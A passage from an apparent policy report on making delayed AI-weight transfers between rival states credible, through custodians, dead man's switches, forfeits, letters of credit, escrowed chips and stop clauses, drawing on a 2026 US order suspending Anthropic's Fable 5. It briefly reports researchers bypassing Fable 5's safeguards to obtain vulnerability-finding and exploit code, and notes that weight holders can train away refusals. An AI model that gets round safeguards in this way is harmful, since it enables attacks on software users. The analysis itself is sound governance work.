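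The file and Assange's statement are on record, but the file's contents and the existence of any automatic mechanism are unconfirmed. Assange later spent about seven years in Ecuador's London embassy and five in a British prison, and no key to the 2010 file is publicly known. In October 2016, after WikiLeaks posted long strings of characters on Twitter, rumours spread that a dead man's switch had fired. But WikiLeaks had labelled the strings pre-commitments, and they looked like hashes of documents, not keys.

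A different WikiLeaks file did open by accident. In 2011 two *Guardian* journalists printed its passphrase in a book, apparently believing it no longer worked. Copies of the file were already circulating, so anyone who had one could use the passphrase to read a full set of unredacted American diplomatic cables. If B holds the encrypted files of M1 from month 0, a mistake that exposed the key would be just as impossible to undo.

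Perimeter was a Soviet system for ordering a nuclear strike after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Valery Yarynich, a former officer in the Soviet missile forces, described it after the Cold War. By his account, the leadership first had to activate the system. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, a crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire. Yarynich said the Soviet Union had considered and rejected a fully automatic version, though popular accounts often describe Perimeter that way. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty.

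According to that account, silence alone would never have started a war. Custodians of M1 could likewise require a second sign, such as a missed deposit, before treating silence as a default.

### False alarms

A message can fail to arrive because an official is ill or a server has crashed. Suppose each monthly message has a 1 percent chance of going missing. The chance that all 18 arrive is 0.99¹⁸, or about 83 percent, so if one missing message triggers release, there is about a 17 percent chance that the custodians release M1 by accident. In roughly two thirds of these accidental releases, M1 would still be A's newest model. By comparison, the chance of an early leak was 0.12 percent with the invented odds used earlier for five custodians and a threshold of three.

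Requiring two misses in a row makes an accidental release much less likely. If each monthly message has a 1 percent chance of being missed, the chance of missing both messages in a given pair of consecutive months is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Eighteen months contain 17 such pairs, so the total chance is about 0.17 percent.

| Messages | Misses in a row before release | Silence before release | Chance of an accidental release in 18 months |
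|---|---|---|---|
| monthly | 1 | 1 month | 17% |
| monthly | 2 | 2 months | 0.17% |
| monthly | 3 | 3 months | 0.002% |
| weekly | 1 | 1 week | 54% |
| weekly | 2 | 2 weeks | 0.8% |
| weekly | 4 | 4 weeks | 0.00007% |

Weekly messages with a limit of four misses are better than monthly messages with a limit of two, because the custodians react sooner and make fewer mistakes.

These figures assume that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. But a lost signing key or a fire would stop several messages in a row. If each message still had a 1 percent chance of being missed overall, but every miss raised the next message's chance to 50 percent, the risk under the two-month rule would rise from 0.17 percent to about 4 percent.

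A warning period would catch many such failures. After the first missed message, the custodians could call A's officials and announce publicly that the countdown had started, then stop it if the messages resumed. The foundation's three months' notice to Qt's owner serves the same purpose. But a long warning also gives a hostile government time to pressure the custodians.

### Who gains by silencing the sharer

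If silence releases M1 immediately, B could get A's newest model in month 2 by keeping A quiet for two months, perhaps by attacking the signing computers or blocking the network. In a war, B could silence A unintentionally and would then receive A's best model as a reward for attacking. The insurance file and Perimeter, by contrast, were meant to harm anyone who silenced their owners.

Others might also want A to go silent. A third state might expect B to pass the weights on, and a competitor of A's company might want that company to lose its main product. An official who thought M1 should be public could trigger the release just by not sending a message.

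A can make itself harder to silence. A signed message is valid however it travels, so A could send it by satellite, print it in newspapers and deliver it through embassies. Any custodian that received it could forward it to the rest. A could also split its signing key so that any three of five officials could sign, and then one kidnapping or one protest would not stop the messages. But this makes it easier for a new government to keep signalling in bad faith, and a thief who stole enough of the key could continue the messages after A's company had collapsed.

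Changing what silence triggers would probably help more. Two missed messages could cancel A's right to object to the release instead of opening M1 at once, and the custodians would still wait until month 18. B would then gain little by silencing A in month 2, and a false alarm would harm A much less. The drawback is that a government that had seized the company in month 2 would have 16 months to pressure the custodians, whereas an immediate release would leave it almost no time.

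B can also fall silent. If its government collapsed in month 12, custodians who followed their instructions would send M1's key to whoever then controlled B's computers. A should therefore ask for a clause like the one in the Qt contract, which lets Qt's owner end the contract, after three months' notice, if KDE has stopped using Qt or has gone 24 months without a free release of its own main software.

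## Making the sharer pay for withholding

No matter how securely custodians or a time lock hold M1, A can still refuse to deposit M2 or M3. A forfeit penalizes that refusal, but it deters A only if the penalty is large enough and A expects to pay it.

### How large the forfeit must be

Let G be A's net gain from withholding M1, after counting the loss of B's cooperation. Let F be the forfeit and *q* the chance that A actually loses it. If A weighs only the expected amounts, it releases M1 when

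q × F ≥ G.

Suppose A would gain $40 billion by withholding M1 and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that anyone will collect the forfeit. F must then be at least 40 / 0.5 = $80 billion. The amounts are invented, but the table shows how quickly F grows as collection becomes less certain.

| Chance that A loses the forfeit | Forfeit needed if A gains $40 billion | Forfeit needed if A gains $80 billion |
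|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| 80% | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| 50% | $80 billion | $160 billion |
| 25% | $160 billion | $320 billion |
| 10% | $400 billion | $800 billion |

A should want a reliable holder if it intends to deliver, because raising the chance of collection from 50 to 80 percent reduces the collateral it must post by $30 billion. If it intends to renege, it should prefer a holder it can pressure later. The estimate of *q* that matters is the one A makes in month 18, which B can't see.

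A could also lose the forfeit after delivering M1, through a mistake or a false claim. If the chance of that is *w*, the condition becomes (q − w) × F ≥ G. With *w* at 10 percent, the minimum forfeit rises from $80 billion to $100 billion, and an honest A would lose $10 billion on average.

The forfeit may have to be just as large when custodians already hold M1, even though A can then only try to block the release and will probably fail. Suppose A has a 20 percent chance of success, which makes trying worth $8 billion to it. If A pays only when M1 fails to arrive, the forfeit still has to be $80 billion, because the penalty, like the gain, applies in only a fifth of cases. If A pays for the attempt itself, and the chance of collection is still 50 percent, $16 billion is enough. But a bribe to a custodian is hard to prove, and if the chance of collection fell to 10 percent, the forfeit would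 again have to be $80 billion. A missed deposit is much easier to prove, because everyone can see in month 24 that the custodians have no M3. A forfeit is therefore probably most effective if it falls due then rather than in month 42.

### If the gain doubles before the release date

The power shift problem can leave a forfeit too small to deter withholding. Suppose the two states agree on a forfeit of $80 billion in month 0, and by month 18 A's gain from withholding M1 has doubled to $80 billion. A's expected loss is still $40 billion, so withholding gives it a net gain of $40 billion. The forfeit would have had to be at least $160 billion to deter A.

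A forfeit based on the average gain can be too small, because A decides whether to deliver M1 after learning the actual gain. Suppose G is equally likely to be $20 billion, $40 billion or $120 billion, and the forfeit has a 50 percent chance of being collected. The average gain is $60 billion, so the forfeit would be set at $120 billion. A would then deliver M1 if G were $20 billion or $40 billion but keep it if G were $120 billion, when B would most want it. Covering all three cases takes a forfeit of $240 billion.

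A could instead add to the deposit as the gain from withholding grows. Futures exchanges similarly demand more collateral from traders whose positions have lost value, and close out those who don't pay. A gain that doubles in 18 months grows by about 3.9 percent a month, so A's first monthly payment on $80 billion would be about $3.1 billion. A would have to lose the whole deposit if it missed a payment. Otherwise it could stop paying, as Iran did with its security account. The deposit should also always cover the gain expected a month later.

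This works for steady growth. If A's company made a breakthrough between two payments, the forfeit would be too small, and A could refuse the next payment and accept the loss. The states also need a way to measure the gain. They could tie the payments to the company's revenue, which auditors can check, but revenue would not include any value M1 has to A's armed forces.

### Letters of credit and performance bonds

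If A merely promises to pay $80 billion, B also has to worry about whether A will keep that promise. Traders and builders solved a smaller version of this problem by having a bank promise the money.

A customer who hires a contractor often asks for a performance bond, which pays out if the contractor fails to do the work. The insurer that issues a traditional American bond may investigate whether the contractor has defaulted before it pays. International contracts more often use a guarantee payable on demand, or a similar American instrument, the standby letter of credit. A standby letter for M1 would work as follows.

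1. A asks a bank to issue a letter in B's favour for $80 billion. The letter lists the documents that B must present to claim the money.
2. If M1 doesn't arrive in month 18, B presents the documents.
3. The bank checks whether they match the list. One common set of rules gives it five banking days.
4. If they match, the bank pays B and recovers the money from A. If A thinks the claim was unjustified, it can sue B afterwards.

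The bank examines only documents and has no duty to find out who is right about the underlying contract. In an English case from the 1970s, Edward Owen Engineering had agreed to build greenhouses in Libya and had given a guarantee for a tenth of the price. The company withdrew because its customer never provided the promised letter of credit, but the customer still claimed on the guarantee. The Court of Appeal held that the bank had to pay, even though the company seemed to be in the right.

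This rule would benefit B, but B has to prove that the custodians never released the key. If the list includes a certificate of this from them, A can block payment by pressing them not to sign. It would be safer for B if the bank paid on B's signed demand alone, unless A had already given it a certificate of delivery from the custodians. A would then lose money if the custodians signed nothing.

The letter should expire some months after the release date so that B has time to claim. Many standby letters renew automatically unless the bank gives notice of non-renewal, in which case B should have the right to draw the full amount.

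Eighty billion dollars is also far more than a bank would normally risk on one customer. Several banks would have to share the letter, or A would have to hand over the money first, which would make the arrangement an escrow account.

### Fraud and sanctions

Courts can stop a bank from paying if the beneficiary's claim is fraudulent. A New York court recognised this exception in 1941, when a buyer alleged that the seller had shipped cow hair and rubbish instead of bristles. The exception is narrow. American law requires the fraud to be material, and English courts want clear evidence of it, so a genuine disagreement about whether A delivered the right version of M1 shouldn't be enough to stop payment. A might still get a temporary order blocking payment while a court considered the matter, but a delay in payment would hurt B less than a delay in releasing the weights.

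Sanctions are a greater danger, because a government can impose them without proving anything about the claim. Before Iran's revolution, many American companies had given Iranian customers standby letters. In August 1979 a federal judge in New York refused to stop a bank from paying about $30 million on one of them. That November the United States froze Iran's assets and barred banks from making such payments. When an Iranian customer claimed on a letter, the American company could record the debt in a blocked account on its own books and keep using the money.

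In 2022 British sanctions delayed payments to companies that had done nothing wrong. The companies had leased aircraft to Russian airlines and held letters of credit issued by a Russian bank and confirmed by UniCredit's London branch. When they claimed payment, UniCredit refused to pay until it had official licences, which took until the autumn. A High Court judge ruled in 2023 that the sanctions had not required UniCredit to wait, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2024.

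A is a state, so if the bank is in its territory, it can use sanctions to block the payment, even on the day B claims it. If A is the United States, choosing a foreign bank isn't enough, because dollar payments usually pass through American banks. B should ask for payment in another currency, and for a promise from the bank's home government to exempt the payment from that government's sanctions.

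### Hostages in trade

In economics, a hostage is an asset that one party to a bargain gives the other as security. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) examines when hostages support trade between companies. A supplier can make a product more cheaply if it builds a specialised plant, but it can't recover the cost if the buyer cancels. The buyer can make its order believable by giving the supplier a hostage to keep after a cancellation. If the hostage is worth as much as the supplier's unrecoverable investment, the buyer bears the full cost of cancelling, so it cancels only when going ahead would waste resources.

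B is in the supplier's position if it dissolves its research teams because it expects M1. Suppose rebuilding them would cost $25 billion. A hostage of that value would compensate B, but A would give it up to gain $40 billion. If B wanted M1 for its security, it may object to this outcome, even though an economist might see no harm in it because B is no worse off and A is better off. B should then insist on a forfeit that matches A's gain instead of its own loss.

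Williamson also considers the danger that the holder will contrive a breach to keep the hostage. He imagines a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. The king does better to send the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. By this reasoning, the best forfeit is something A values but the holder can hardly use, so cash is a poor choice. But a holder with no use for the forfeit also has little reason to take it after a real breach, and might let A off in return for a favour. The arrangement works only if the holder prefers to return the forfeit when A delivers and to take it when A doesn't.

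Each side can also give the other a hostage. Williamson's main example is oil companies that supply each other in different regions, so that each depends on the other's deliveries. Similarly, A and B could each post a forfeit, and B would lose its forfeit if inspectors caught it racing.

### Assets in escrow

Patell and Guest give the fullest discussion of a forfeit for an AI promise. They consider having the United States place assets with a third party to back its pledge of restraint. In their formal model, as above, if the forfeit is certain to be collected, the deposit must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the pledge. In the basic version of the model, an aggressive government would also post such a deposit to avoid an attack, so the deposit is no evidence of whether a government is aggressive. B would therefore learn little about A's intentions from a forfeit, and should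 rely on it only as long as it remains large enough.

Patell and Guest identify three difficulties: when to return the assets, how much to deposit, and how to stop a powerful state from taking them back. The timing is difficult in their case because a pledge of restraint never ends. If the United States recovered its assets on a fixed date, it could behave until then and attack the next day. They suggest returning the assets a considerable time after the country reaches some level of AI capability, which would give its rivals time to catch up or negotiate. A release of weights has a natural end, since B can confirm that M1 works. But if A recovers everything in month 18, it has nothing at stake when M3's deposit falls due in month 24. Keeping one forfeit in place for the whole series would avoid this problem until the last model.

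The size of the deposit is harder to settle, because one big enough to deter an aggressive government may be politically impossible. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, so that it still deters a country that AI has made richer, or using things that AI wouldn't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Artefacts fit Williamson's reasoning well, because a foreign government could hardly sell another country's founding documents. But it is unclear whether A's leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to get them back.

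Patell and Guest argue that the holder's threat to destroy the assets means an aggressor would have to attack the holder and its main target at the same time. B also benefits because everyone knows when M1 is due. The holder can act as soon as the deadline passes, and if A raids the holder in month 17, B learns a month early that M1 may not be coming. But B gets nothing if the holder destroys the forfeit.

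### Chips in another country

AI chips can serve as collateral while still earning money. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of them in a jurisdiction over which it has little control, and use them remotely for training and serving customers. If the United States broke its pledge, that jurisdiction could seize or destroy the chips. They could stay there indefinitely, so nobody would have to set a return date.

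In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose something similar as part of a system for checking compliance with AI agreements. Their neutral data centre would stand in a third country, and nothing would normally enter or leave without both sides' consent. It would mainly run tests on secret data, but states could also use it for ordinary AI work. A state that left the agreement would risk losing its chips there. Harack and colleagues suggest that participants move more of their computing power into neutral territory gradually and at the same pace, so that each can reassure the other without taking the whole risk at once.

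Chips have an advantage over cash because computing power may become more valuable if AI does, so the forfeit could grow along with A's temptation to withhold. But individual chips lose value as they age. If they lost 30 percent a year, chips bought for $80 billion would be worth about $47 billion after 18 months, and A would have to keep replacing them. What A loses also depends on how quickly it can buy more. A shortage would make the loss larger than the purchase price, while a company with spare chips at home might lose little.

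The host might also be tempted to seize the chips. If it wanted its own AI industry, it could gain a great deal by finding a breach, and it might study the models running on the chips as well. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the host could always take the site by force, and that securing such a facility raises problems with no publicly known solution. Both sides might therefore reserve the right to wipe or destroy the site's memory devices. A could limit the damage by using the site only for models it had already released to B, but it could then do less work there.

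A could keep its chips on its own territory if they needed regular licences to run. Harack and colleagues describe a system in which the other side controls the licences, so a state that left the agreement would have its hardware disabled. With a well-designed lock on each chip, this might be very hard to undo. The system would also let B switch off A's data centres during an unrelated dispute. Splitting control of the licences among several parties, as custodians split a key, would make that harder.

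### Russia's reserves

In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the G7 countries froze the Russian central bank's reserves. This was the largest recent test of whether a state can lose the use of its assets abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts the amount frozen at around €260 billion. Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades, held more than €193 billion of that. The freeze did not cover Russia's gold or its holdings of Chinese yuan.

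Russia had not pledged the reserves as security for anything, so they were not strictly a forfeit. The risk of losing them also did not prevent the invasion, probably in part because Russia did not expect to lose access to so much. A forfeit for M1 would have to be explicit, so that A expects the penalty, and in place beforehand, since A could otherwise bring its money home in month 17.

The holders have had purposes of their own, and the EU used the earnings to support Ukraine. The assets at Euroclear earned €3.9 billion in interest in 2025, of which EU rules required Euroclear to pass €2.6 billion to the European Commission (Centre for European Reform, 2025). *Belgium points Ukraine to next year's European loan* (Zoria, 2026) reports that such earnings back an earlier loan to Ukraine while the principal remains untouched.

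In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite. Until then, all member states had to renew it every six months. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Sues Euroclear* (2025), the change stopped Hungary and Slovakia from vetoing a renewal, and was also partly meant to reassure Belgium and win its support for a loan to Ukraine based on the assets. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations. An American-backed peace plan had proposed a different use for the same money.

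Belgium feared that Russia would sue and that other EU countries would leave it to pay the costs. The member states dropped the plan and agreed on a conventional €90 billion loan, as The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026) reports. Russia's central bank had already sued Euroclear in Moscow, and in September 2026 it challenged the EU regulation that prevents it from recovering its money, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

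The Russian assets came up again that autumn. *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (Euronews, 2026) discusses whether a European custodian could overcome Belgium's objections. In October, Belgium's prime minister told parliament he was certain that the Commission would not reopen the debate, according to *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The same article puts Euroclear's holdings at roughly €185 billion. A summit in late November ended without agreement on a further €45 billion loan to Ukraine, and *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (Eyal, 2026) reports that the Russian assets were still in dispute. In early December 2026, Russia's reserves were still frozen and had not been given to Ukraine.

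A holder can keep A's forfeit because of a dispute that has nothing to do with M1. Freezing A's money may be enough to deter A, but it doesn't compensate B, and a holder that fears lawsuits may never pay B anything.

Dividing the forfeit among several countries would reduce both A's chance of escaping the penalty and its loss if one holder took the money for reasons of its own. Suppose four countries each hold a quarter of the $80 billion and each independently has a 50 percent chance of enforcing the forfeit. A's expected loss is $40 billion, the same as with a single holder, but its chance of losing nothing falls from 50 percent to about 6 percent. If one holder took its share for reasons of its own, A would lose $20 billion and still have $60 billion at stake.

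## Who can still stop a release, and who should

A government can block a model release by one of its own companies much faster than anyone could collect a forfeit. In June 2026 the United States did this with two Anthropic models that customers were already using.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including small AI classifiers that blocked requests connected with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the American government before the launch. Reuters quoted a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military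 intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026).

Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to have a licence to provide either model to any other country or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. The requirement applied "until further notice" (quoted in News Times, 2026), and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

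Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but he gave no details of the danger. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it says the government's own testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

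On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

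Even if A's company fully intends to send M1 to B in month 18, it could receive a letter like this that day. A custodian with an office in A could receive one too. Approval from another part of A's government would offer little protection, since Fable 5 apparently had such approval.

### The legal basis, and the rules since

The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that chip companies regularly receive these letters about Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national.

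Lutnick relied on two powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce may place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and it may require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these powers to impose a worldwide requirement.

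Lawyers also doubted that letting somebody use a model counts as an export. Since 2009 Commerce had advised companies that remote use of software on an American server was not an export if the user could not download the code. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the order a week later.

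These doubts would not help B much, because B is supposed to receive the weights, while a user of Fable 5 only receives answers to prompts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is sceptical about the order but accepts that giving someone the weights probably releases technology in the legal sense. A government would therefore have a stronger legal case for blocking M1 than Commerce had for cutting off Fable 5.

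In January 2025 the Biden administration created a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce formally removed the category for model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US now has no standing control written for weights, but another letter could quickly impose one on a particular model. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce could also publish a temporary control for all models above some technical threshold.

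The administration has another framework for AI models, which it had not published by October 2026. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), one of the unknowns is whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. If A were the United States, B would need an answer before giving up anything in month 0.

The November rule could also limit what B does with the weights. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more computing power than roughly 760 NVIDIA H100 chips to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. If B were China, its companies could probably still rent enough chips to run M1, but they would need chips of their own to offer it to a whole country.

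### If the deposit and keys are already abroad

Suppose B has held the encrypted files since month 0, and five custodians outside A each hold a share of the key. An order to A's company in month 18 then comes too late to stop the release, and each custodian can send its share in less than a second.

A could still order the custodians to stop. American export controls cover re-exports, in which an item goes from one foreign country to another, and Lutnick's letter covered them too. A custodian in Switzerland that sent its share to B might face penalties in A or lose its American bank. But A's police could not enter its office, and a custodian that did no business in A would have less to fear. If two of the five custodians were in A and obeyed the order, B's chance of getting the key would fall from 94 to 51 percent, using the earlier odds. All five should send their shares at the same minute,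 so that A has no time to stop the others after the first is sent.

It is less clear whether A's company needs a licence to make the deposit. American officials have long treated sending code abroad or offering it for download there as an export, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But since 2016 the rules have exempted files with strong end-to-end encryption, provided the sender does not give any third party the means of decrypting them and does not deliberately store them in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo.

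This exception suits a company that backs up its own files better than it suits A and B. The custodians are third parties, and although none of them can decrypt M1 alone, the rules don't seem to cover a key split into pieces. If B were China, storing the files there would fall outside the exception. Anyone who knowingly sends a key needs the same permission as for sending what it unlocks, so the deposit might need no licence in month 0, but the release could still need one in month 18.

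A and B could deal with this by agreeing that A will license the deposit, the key shares and the release together in month 0. B should ask for that, because custodians will be reluctant to accept a key share without a licence. But Commerce can suspend or revoke an export licence without notice, so the licence would not guarantee the release. It would mainly ensure that if A changed its mind, the change would be public. A treaty could also make revoking the licence a breach.

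### Published weights and free speech

American export rules largely exempt software that anyone can obtain, and the 2025 control on weights applied only to closed models. A's company might therefore need a licence to send M1 to B alone, but none to post it on the internet, where B could download it. So A's export office could find it harder to block a promise to publish M1 in month 18 than a promise to deliver it to B alone. But publication would also make M1 available to every criminal group in the world. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they are public, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints.

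The exemption partly reflects the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption code without a licence. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code was protected expression and that the licensing rules were unlawful. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in the meantime, so the case settled less than Bernstein's supporters had hoped.

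Programmers write source code for one another to read, but nobody can read M1's weights that way, which makes it harder to call them speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question open, but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. The US Supreme Court set a model for such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, and had to go to court and prove its case if it wanted to block a film. Under similar rules, a government could not hold back M1 "until further notice" without giving a judge its reasons.

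These protections would help A's company if it wanted to release M1 and A's government objected. They would do little for B, because a foreign state could hardly claim the right for itself. If the company wanted to keep M1, it might argue that forcing it to hand over the weights was compelled speech.

### A danger found during the lag

Some releases should be stopped, although this report has so far treated a government's power to stop one as a problem for B to design around. In the opening case, for example, testers find in month 15 that M1 can guide a beginner to a dangerous pathogen.

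Testing in month 0 would not necessarily prevent this. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, but the report that alarmed the government appeared within days of the launch. Weights can also become more dangerous over time, because people find better ways to prompt a model, train it further or connect it to other tools.

A model that is fairly safe as a service can be dangerous once someone else has its weights. Anthropic defends Fable 5 with classifiers, monitoring, and 30-day retention of customers' data so that it can study attacks. These defences run on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. When somebody found a weakness, the company could add a classifier in two weeks. If M1's weights go to B, B won't have these defences, B can train away any refusals left in the model, and A can't send a correction that B has to install. The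 inspectors who check the deposit in month 0 should therefore test M1 without its safeguards. They would then find many of the dangers before A made the deposit, and the two states could leave that model out of the bargain. They would need a stop clause only for dangers the inspectors missed.

### When a delay protects anyone

Stopping a release protects people only if it keeps the AI model from someone who would do harm with it and has no substitute. Commey uses this idea to model public release with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign agencies, seek a substitute through theft, imitation or other means. Defenders, such as software maintainers, also seek one but have fewer ways to get it. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to obtain.

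Each of the first two groups finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ per year. The chance that a group still has none after *t* years is

e^(−λt),

and publishing the model at that point adds this fraction of its usefulness to what the group could expect to have anyway. In Commey's illustrative values, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they need about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. After 18 months, adversaries would lack a substitute with a probability of 24 percent and defenders with a probability of 35 percent. If the model is equally useful to both, publication then adds more to the defenders. Whenever adversaries find substitutes faster, withholding a model gives them an advantage over defenders.

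Publication is not necessarily better, because it gives the model's full usefulness to opportunistic attackers who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. Commey compared four policies at 2,048 combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards did best in 44 percent of them, giving the model to selected defenders first in 31 percent, keeping control in 18 percent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages reflect the ranges of values Commey chose and are not probabilities. Narrower ranges cut the share for keeping control to 8 percent, and wider ones raised it to 32 percent. With the basic values, the best head start for defenders was 1.72 years. This is at most limited support for an 18-month lag, because Commey capped the head start at two years and warns against reading the result as a recommendation.

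The model is more useful for deciding how long a stop should last. Suppose that people can build a defence against the danger, for instance by repairing the software that M1 can break into, and that they finish at a rate of μ per year. If A postpones the release by τ years, the chance that the defence is ready before the release and before an adversary finds a substitute is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

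The table applies this to Commey's basic values and to an example in which defenders are slow and adversaries fast.

| Postponement | μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 | μ = 0.5, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | 3% |
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 12 months | 70% | 11% |
| no limit | 72% | 11% |

In both cases, most of the benefit comes in the first six months. After that, stopping the release mainly keeps the model from B. A pathogen could be different because new vaccines and air filters may take years to spread, in which case a short delay would achieve little.

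Commey's model covers publishing weights, and several of its terms change when the weights go to only one state. Unless B leaks or publishes M1, opportunistic attackers get nothing, and neither do defenders outside B. The case for stopping a transfer therefore depends on what B would do with M1 and how well B would guard it. If B already has an equally dangerous model, stopping the transfer does not reduce what B can do.

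A cannot stop the release because it would make B stronger, since A accepted that in month 0. Lutnick's stated worry was that the models might reach foreign military intelligence. If B is a state with an army, M1 will almost certainly reach its military intelligence, so a stop clause that included this ground would let A block every release. The clause should cover only serious dangers that the two sides did not know about at the time of deposit and that would threaten people well beyond their own rivalry.

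### A stop that the sharer controls

If A alone decides whether a danger is serious enough, it can again choose whether to release M1. The clause would also reduce P, the penalty for withholding, because A could keep M1 without breaking the agreement. A could do this without lying, because a model good enough to be worth keeping will almost always have some ability that worries an honest official, and a government that wants to keep the model will listen to that official more readily.

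To illustrate how this would affect B's trust, suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 20 turns out to be truly dangerous during the lag and A always stops it, and that A falsely claims a danger for 30 percent of safe models because it wants to keep them. A would then stop 33.5 percent of releases. Only about 15 percent of those stops would involve a real danger, so B would have good reason to doubt any given warning, even a true one.

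Suppose an independent panel must confirm each stop and judges correctly nine times in ten. About 61 percent of confirmed stops would then be for a real danger, and A would wrongly keep M1 in 3 percent of cases instead of 28.5 percent. However, in one case out of 200, the panel would wrongly reject a stop and B would receive a dangerous model. With a time lock that B can open alone, B would receive the model in all ten dangerous cases out of 200, because nobody could stop the release.

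The June order had nearly every feature that B should fear in a stop clause. The government acted alone and set no end date, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the problem. Some observers suspected another motive, because the government had blacklisted the company earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government may still have been sincere, but outsiders could not tell, and B would be just as unable to tell if a stop clause were used.

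### Asking the recipient to agree

The simplest alternative is to let A postpone or cancel a release only if B consents. Two states can always renegotiate their own bargain, so this needs little more than a rule specifying whose signatures the custodians must accept. It also protects B's bargaining position, because the custodians release M1 if talks fail, so A has to offer B at least as much as M1 is worth to B. Under a bare promise, A would keep M1 if talks failed, and B would have to accept whatever A offered.

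Consent works best when the danger threatens B as much as anyone. A government that believed M1 could help one of its own citizens start an epidemic might well agree to wait. It would have less reason to agree if the danger fell mainly on other countries, or if it wanted the dangerous ability itself. B could then deny a real danger and insist on its rights. It could also believe the warning but withhold consent until A paid it or promised M2 early.

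B might also refuse in good faith because it had heard too many false warnings. A would want to show B the evidence, but a full demonstration might teach B's scientists how to make the pathogen. A sealed test that returned only a score would reveal less, but it would also be less convincing, especially if A had chosen the questions.

A can also abuse consent by threatening B with tariffs or worse until it signs. The custodians could require B to confirm its consent publicly after a few weeks, which might expose crude pressure but wouldn't remove it. B's consent should be one way to stop a release, but if it is the only way, a recipient that doesn't care about the danger can refuse to stop a release that endangers everyone.

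### A neutral panel with a deadline

A panel could settle disagreements between A and B. The two states would choose its members and their replacements in month 0, because a state that benefits from having no panel will block appointments later. Thirty days should usually be enough for a ruling. The dispute over Fable 5 took 18 days from order to settlement, and the American government's voluntary review of new models, which President Trump set up on 2 June 2026, allows up to 30 days.

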